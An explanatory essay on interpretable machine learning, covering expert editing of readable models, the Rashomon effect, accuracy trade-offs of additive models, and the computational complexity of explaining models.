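How to interpret the accuracy figures depends on which data the network will be used on. Editing by hand lowered accuracy on the original data by 19 points, and CoExplain's tuning recovered about half of that. On the guideline data, both kinds of editing raised accuracy by more than 20 points, although the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues describe CoExplain's performance as near-optimal, which is generous given that its network was nine points less accurate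 than the unedited one on the original data.

CoExplain cut editing time by more than half. Chen and colleagues also estimated that retraining the heart-disease network to the same level of agreement with the guideline would take 148 labelled examples, or about 16 minutes of labelling.

The study provides little evidence about experts. The knowledge that participants put into the network was mostly a rule the researchers had given them minutes earlier. Participants also accepted about 90% of the changes the software suggested. When the software kept dropping the age of a house from the rules, one participant concluded that "maybe I should just follow the AI". A practising estate agent might have resisted the suggestions, or might have insisted on a mistaken rule. Chen and colleagues warn that people may defer too readily to the software or insist on mistaken rules, and they leave studies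 of domain experts to future work.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

An editor first has to notice that something is wrong, and a readable model does not always help with that. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the model's formula, which in its simplest form added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount.

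People who saw the simple formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than other people did. They were also worse at correcting a bad prediction. The model overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula stayed closer to that price than people who could not.

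The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It came back in the fourth, except when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

These participants were lay people judging one apartment at a time, which is a different job from reviewing a model before anyone uses it. The researchers did review the formula, and they used its large weight on bathrooms to design an apartment that the model would get wrong. A hospital might therefore do better to have doctors review the curves in advance than to show them the curves with every patient. If it does show the curves with each patient, the experiments suggest asking for the doctor's own estimate first.

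### Experts adjusting a language model's decisions

Researchers more often ask practising experts to read a model than to change it. For instance, *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) collected the views of health professionals and AI developers on the readability and usefulness of explanations from a 301-rule risk model.

A more recent experiment did let experts edit. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, use a language model to build a small readable model for decisions such as whether to approve a loan. The language model proposes yes-or-no factors, such as whether the applicant has a stable job. It then judges many combinations of them on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Software fits a formula to these judgements and learns at the same time what number each phrase stands for:

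z = α + Σ βⱼfⱼ + Σ γᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ

where each f is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the probability of approval is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a new applicant, the language model only works out which factors hold, and fills in likely values for those the application leaves open. The formula makes the decision, so an edit to the formula takes effect although the language model itself has not changed.

A user can exclude a factor by setting its β and all its γs to 0, which removes its influence on the formula completely. When the researchers prompted language models to ignore a factor, its influence fell by only 6% to 43%. Experts can also ask for one factor to count, say, twice as much as another. The software measures a factor's influence by switching it from 0 to 1 in every combination of the other factors and averaging the change in probability. It then looks for new parameters that give the requested ratio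 and change the other factors' averages as little as possible.

He and colleagues report that experts' edits corrected 38% of the system's errors, while equivalent feedback in words to a language model that reasoned step by step corrected 12%. The comparison favours editing, but it leaves out any correct answers that the edits made wrong, so it doesn't show whether the experts improved the system overall. Because these were yes-or-no decisions, reversing every answer would have corrected every error but also made every correct answer wrong.

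### Telling a repair from a mistake

When an expert and a model disagree, either may be wrong. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues examined many such disagreements at once. They trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care using 126 rules, each of which picks out a group of patients. Fifteen clinicians rated the risk of every group compared with patients in general, without seeing how many had died. The researchers then ranked the groups by the clinicians' ratings and by actual deaths, and looked for the largest gaps between the two rankings.

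Some of the gaps came from faults in the data. The database gave patients with breathing tubes the lowest possible score for consciousness because nobody could test their responses. The clinicians took a low score to mean grave danger. They were right about low-scoring patients without a tube, 28% of whom died, but only 19% of those with a tube did. In other cases the clinicians were mistaken, overrating the danger of being over 80 for patients whose other measurements were sound and underrating the danger of high urea and bilirubin in the blood, which doctors already know are warning signs.

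The researchers next removed the most disputed rules and tested the remaining ones. Removing rules made predictions worse on held-out patients from the same database. But removing the most disputed rules made predictions better on the same patients after the database's maintainers had recoded their records, and on new patients from the following four years. Removing more rules, until only the 53 least disputed remained, made these predictions worse again.

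So the usual check, a random set of held-out cases, can reject a good edit. Those cases share the faults of the training data, so a model that relies on those faults will score well on them. Gennatas and colleagues point out that if software used such a set to choose how much weight to give the clinicians' judgments, it would set the weight to zero, given enough data. They recommend testing on data from other institutions. But new data can support an edit only if the misleading pattern is absent from it, so data from other hospitals would not support the asthma edit if they also sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care.

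Sometimes a strange pattern should be fixed in the data rather than in the model. *Supporting long-term condition management* describes a clinical team who saw, in a plot of SHAP scores, that longer hospital stays seemed to lower the risk of readmission within 90 days. The data scientists found that they had started counting the 90 days at admission instead of discharge. A patient still in hospital after 90 days could not be readmitted in that period, so the model had learned that very long stays were safe. They corrected the definition. If the model had been additive, a doctor could have raised the curve for length of stay to make it look sensible, but the wrong outcomes would have stayed in the data and could have distorted other curves.

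Experts also disagree with each other. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment that gave a lower score to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one because other features already covered inexperience and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another would not change it without asking a finance expert, and another kept the trend but smoothed out small bumps. One of the seven worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

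Another participant thought retraining a model until it learned the expected pattern was more objective. Liyanage and Thayasivam did something similar with a model that predicts income. They let software choose the training settings, with a penalty for predicting high incomes at different rates for men and women. The average contribution of sex fell from 0.437 to 0.140, and the AUC stayed at about 0.93. But people still had to decide that sex should not matter. Other features, such as marital status, can also carry some of the same information.

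GAM Changer offers some protection against bad edits. It shows which patients a change affects, which is how the pneumonia team saw that raising the predicted risk for people over 100 would mostly affect women. It also saves each edit as a dated snapshot with a note of the reason, so an auditor can question the edit and restore the earlier version. Wang and colleagues concede that users can still add a harmful bias, by accident or on purpose.

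A second opinion might catch more, but Hegselmann and colleagues expected that other reviewers would often have disagreed with theirs about which curves to remove. Gennatas and colleagues suggest a way to take such disagreement into account. Instead of deleting disputed rules, training can shrink their weights by adding a penalty such as

λ Σ (|Δₖ| / sₖ) |cₖ|

where cₖ is the weight of rule k, Δₖ is the gap between the clinicians' ranking and the data's, and sₖ is how much the clinicians differed among themselves. A rule loses most of its weight when the clinicians agree with each other that the data is wrong, and less when they are divided. A milder version of this penalty gave results similar to those from deleting rules.

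## What readability costs in accuracy, labour and size

Doctors could redraw the curves of an additive model because somebody had chosen that kind of model. Many people believe that choosing a readable model means accepting worse predictions. Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests, argued in 2001 that accurate models generally have to be complicated, and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the "Occam dilemma". In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that this conflict does not exist for a large class of problems, and uses another of Breiman's observations to explain why.

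### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one

Breiman had noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. The name for this, the Rashomon effect, comes from a Kurosawa film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the idea precise. Given a class F of models, the *Rashomon set* is

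{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ}

where L is a model's average error on the training data and θ is the extra error that people are willing to tolerate.

If this set is large, some of its members are probably simple. Semenova and colleagues give the example of 100,000 models, 1% of them good. If 526 of the models are simple and scattered at random among the rest, the chance that at least one simple model is good is about 1 − 0.99⁵²⁶, or 99.5%. If only 0.1% of all the models are good, this chance falls to about 41%.

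In practice, simple models are not scattered at random, as the paper acknowledges. For instance, no straight-line model can follow a curve, so if one fails for that reason, they all do. Another theorem in the paper replaces the assumption of random scatter with two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple one within a distance δ, and models that close together must differ in error by at most Kδ, for some fixed K. Suppose the lowest error is 0.20, anything up to 0.22 is acceptable, K is 1 and δ is 0.01. A complex model with an error of 0.205 then has a simple neighbour with an error of at most 0.215, which is acceptable. A larger Rashomon set can contain more of these simple neighbours.

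The first condition, that the best complex model has a simple neighbour, is enough to ensure that a good simple model exists, however few other good models there are. Whether the complex model has such a neighbour depends on how large a "simple" model may be. Decision trees, which give the same answer throughout each region of the data, can approximate any smooth function, but the standard upper bound on their error shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of regions and d the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving that bound takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many regions, so the nearest tree may be far too large to read.

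Most of these conditions are hard to check, but Semenova and colleagues suggest comparing how well different methods do on a dataset. If several do equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and it is worth searching for a readable model in it. The larger pneumonia dataset is an example, since every method in the table of AUCs scored between 0.84 and 0.86.

Rudin argues that simple models can match complex ones when outcomes are noisy. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, so no model can predict perfectly, and much of the extra detail a complex model could learn is due to chance. Whether a photograph shows a chair, by contrast, does not depend on chance. Rudin puts computer vision and language in this less noisy category, where complex networks dominate, and does not expect simple models to match them.

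Rudin also counts more models as simple than Breiman probably did. She includes additive models and carefully optimised decision trees if they fit on a sheet of paper, whereas Breiman seems to have meant linear models and trees grown one split at a time. When Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman in 2001 that a scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights, Breiman called it an exception.

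### Comparisons on tables of data

In tabular data, each row is a case and each column is a feature. Liyanage and Thayasivam quote AUCs for three tabular datasets from the software documentation for Explainable Boosting Machines, the additive models with staircase curves. XGBoost is a widely used program for boosted trees.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | Additive model |
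|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The additive model did at least as well as XGBoost on all three, but these results are weak evidence because they come from the additive model's own documentation and even logistic regression was within about 0.02 of the best score each time.

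Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, using an additive model with pair terms on 300 datasets from a public benchmark. The model ranked 11th of 29 at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at each of two kinds of classification. The leaders included boosted trees and recent neural networks. The neural networks' results count against Rudin's remark that they "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, although not all benchmark datasets are noisy.

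The researchers did not tune their model's settings, so it might have ranked higher. But it is much harder to read than the models that doctors edited, because it starts with a map for every pair of features. The 46 features of the pneumonia data would produce 1,035 maps instead of ten. Leaving out the pairs made the model's predictions worse.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested what happens when new cases come from a region that the training data left out, as when a hospital starts admitting a different kind of patient. On 18 of 22 datasets, their additive model lost less R² (the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for) than LightGBM, another boosted-tree program. Its average advantage was 0.25, but two datasets supplied more than half of that, and the median was 0.12. They attribute the advantage to the model's smooth curves, so it may not extend to models with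 staircase curves.

Simpler models can lose more accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025), which introduces its own neural network built on sparse-autoencoder features, reports F1 scores on seven datasets. On four of them, the better of logistic regression and a single decision tree scored within 0.04 of XGBoost. On the other three, the tree trailed XGBoost by 0.04, 0.10 and 0.19, and logistic regression trailed it by more than 0.4 each time.

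*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best, and linear models did worst. For classification, the boosting machines were slightly ahead, but most methods' results overlapped. The paper also found an "interpretability tax" in computing time, because methods that search for a very small model take much longer to train.

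For tabular data, someone who wants a readable model should try an additive model with a few pairwise interaction terms before concluding that readability reduces accuracy. The loss is often small, but it depends on the dataset, and a single tree or a linear model risks a larger one.

### Images, text and control

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that boosted trees generally outperform neural networks on tabular data but fall behind on very large datasets with poorly defined features, because each branch tests only one feature. Pixels are an extreme case, since no single pixel shows whether a pedestrian is in the road.

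A readable model for images therefore has to be built on a network that recognises what is in them. The concept layers that Koh and colleagues tested lowered accuracy by at least 2.4 percentage points on birds but not at all on knee X-rays. Rules extracted from a trained network can lose much more accuracy. The largest language model with a concept layer scores below competing models, though differences in training explain part of that gap.

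In control tasks, people also have to decide what the rules may refer to. In the building simulation used by Graf and Emami, the ordinary network received 26 measurements, the readable tree four and the hand-written rule two. Limiting the inputs keeps the tree small, but somebody has to know beforehand which four matter. Somebody also has to translate the simulator's streams of numbers into statements a rule can use, such as "electricity is about to get expensive". Graf and Emami use the phrase "the more learnable, the less interpretable" to sum up the tension in training such models.

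Nobody has a set of rules that can summarise a contract, translate it and answer questions about it, so no rule-based model competes with language models on general-purpose language tasks. A sceptic could conclude that readable models matter little, since so much of the progress in AI has come from language models.

Defenders of readable models reply that many decisions with serious consequences, such as whether to grant bail or a loan, rest on a few dozen recorded facts. Rudin's example is a project to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using dispatchers' notes and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The engineers could also read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team fix the data, which made the predictions more accurate.

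I find this reply convincing for decisions whose inputs already come as a table, but many decisions also depend on other kinds of evidence, such as a hospital's scans and doctors' notes. In those cases, a network can extract the facts and a small formula can make the decision, as in the system He and colleagues built for loans.

### Naming and labelling the concepts

Dividing the work this way requires a list of concepts and, usually, examples labelled with them. Labelling Koh and colleagues' 11,788 bird photographs for all 112 attributes takes 1.3 million yes-or-no judgements, or more than 700 hours at two seconds each. Labelling concepts in X-rays requires a trained reader, who is slower and more expensive.

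Additive models avoid most of this labelling work because the columns of a table already have names. The hospital's staff in effect supplied the labels when they filled in the records. Systems like DeepProbLog avoid the work by learning symbols from final answers alone, but they need a correct rule in advance and may learn reasoning shortcuts.

*Label-free* concept models use pretrained language and vision models to propose concepts and match them to the network's internal activity. Marra and colleagues warn that these models can inherit the pretrained models' misunderstandings of what a concept means. Someone who plans to edit rules about "bone spurs" would still need a radiologist to check a sample of the labels, though this is far less work than labelling everything.

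### The cost of exact reasoning

Reasoning over symbols can also take too much computing time. DeepProbLog calculates its probabilities by summing over combinations of symbols, which is called *weighted model counting*, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Two single digits have 100 combinations, but two fifteen-digit numbers have 10³⁰.

A program can shortcut addition by working column by column and storing only the carry, which leaves 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 combinations per column and 3,000 altogether. Software searches for similar shortcuts by compiling the rules into an *arithmetic circuit*, a fixed series of additions and multiplications that it can reuse for every example. But for some rules, the circuit itself grows exponentially.

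The general problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most researchers believe none exists.

Marra and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the computation. A program can sample some of the combinations and estimate the total. It can also keep a lower and an upper bound on the total and stop when they are close enough. In the earlier example of two digits that sum to 1, the pair 0 + 1 contributes 0.48. If the program has also found pairs with other sums whose probabilities total 0.45, the answer must lie between 0.48 and 0.55. A third option is to train a neural network to predict the result of the calculation. Graphics processors can speed up the circuits, but don't stop them from growing.

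A shortcut that computes a bound still gives the reader a guarantee about the rules as written. If a network predicts the result instead, the rules no longer compute the answer, and someone has to measure how faithful the rules are, as with a post-hoc explanation. Marra and colleagues object to the blanket claim that symbolic methods cannot scale, since the difficulty depends on the problem.

### Too large to read

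A model can be completely explicit and still be too big for anyone to follow. Billa and colleagues limited their decision trees to a depth of six, because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. Each extra level can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth six has at most 64 leaves and a tree of depth twelve has at most 4,096.

A doctor could still trace one patient through twelve questions in the larger tree. Reviewing or editing the whole tree would be harder, because a test for asthma could appear in hundreds of places and the doctor would have to find and change each one. Additive models keep asthma in one graph, but they can also become large. The reviewers in Münster spent about three minutes on each graph, and at that rate 1,035 pair maps would take them about 52 hours. Models don't always need to be so large. On the diabetes data described earlier, about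 28 rules did almost as well as a huge decision tree.

Merry and colleagues propose a test that takes size into account. A model passes if people can attach a verified statement to each of its parts, and to each way the parts combine, until the statements cover the whole model. A large regression model may fail this test even though all its weights are visible, while a neural network with few connections could pass. Merry and colleagues also distinguish models that people could explain from models that people have explained. They work through the full explanation for PREDICT, a formula that doctors in New Zealand use to estimate the risk of heart disease.

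### Asking a computer instead

When a model is too large to read, people can use software to answer particular questions about it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues worked out how hard such questions are to answer for models with yes-or-no inputs in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). In the table, "fast" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other entries name classes of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

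| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs settle it, whatever the others are? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many cases get a "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

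Suppose a linear model adds 3, 2 and 1 points for three conditions and flags any patient with at least 3.5 points. A patient with all three has 6 points. Software can find the smallest change that removes the flag by starting with the condition worth the most points. Removing it leaves 3 points, which is below the threshold. In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so in the worst case software may have to try combinations. With 63 inputs, there are 1,953 pairs, 39,711 triples and more than 100 billion sets of ten.

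Someone refused a loan by a tree or a linear model can get an exact answer about what would have changed the decision, even if the model is too large to read. With a large network, the lender may have to settle for an approximate answer. Which type of model is easier to analyse depends on the question. Trees are better than linear models for counting cases but worse for finding the smallest set of inputs that settles a decision. Barceló and colleagues also show that this count is easy to approximate for a linear model but not for a network.

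These results describe the worst case, so questions about a particular network may be much easier to answer. They also measure computation rather than human understanding, so even a tree with a million leaves counts as fast. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) extends the analysis to additive models. The first three questions can be answered quickly if each input has only a few possible values. They become hard if inputs can take any value and the curves come from neural networks or boosted trees, because software may be unable to find each curve's highest and lowest points quickly. The staircase curves that doctors edited have a limited number of steps, so software can find these points by listing the step heights.

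Counting remains #P-complete for additive models even when each input has only a few values. A hospital would face this problem if it wanted to know what share of all possible asthmatic patients, not only those in its records, an edited model would send home. Rounding the model's numbers to fewer digits can make the count manageable.
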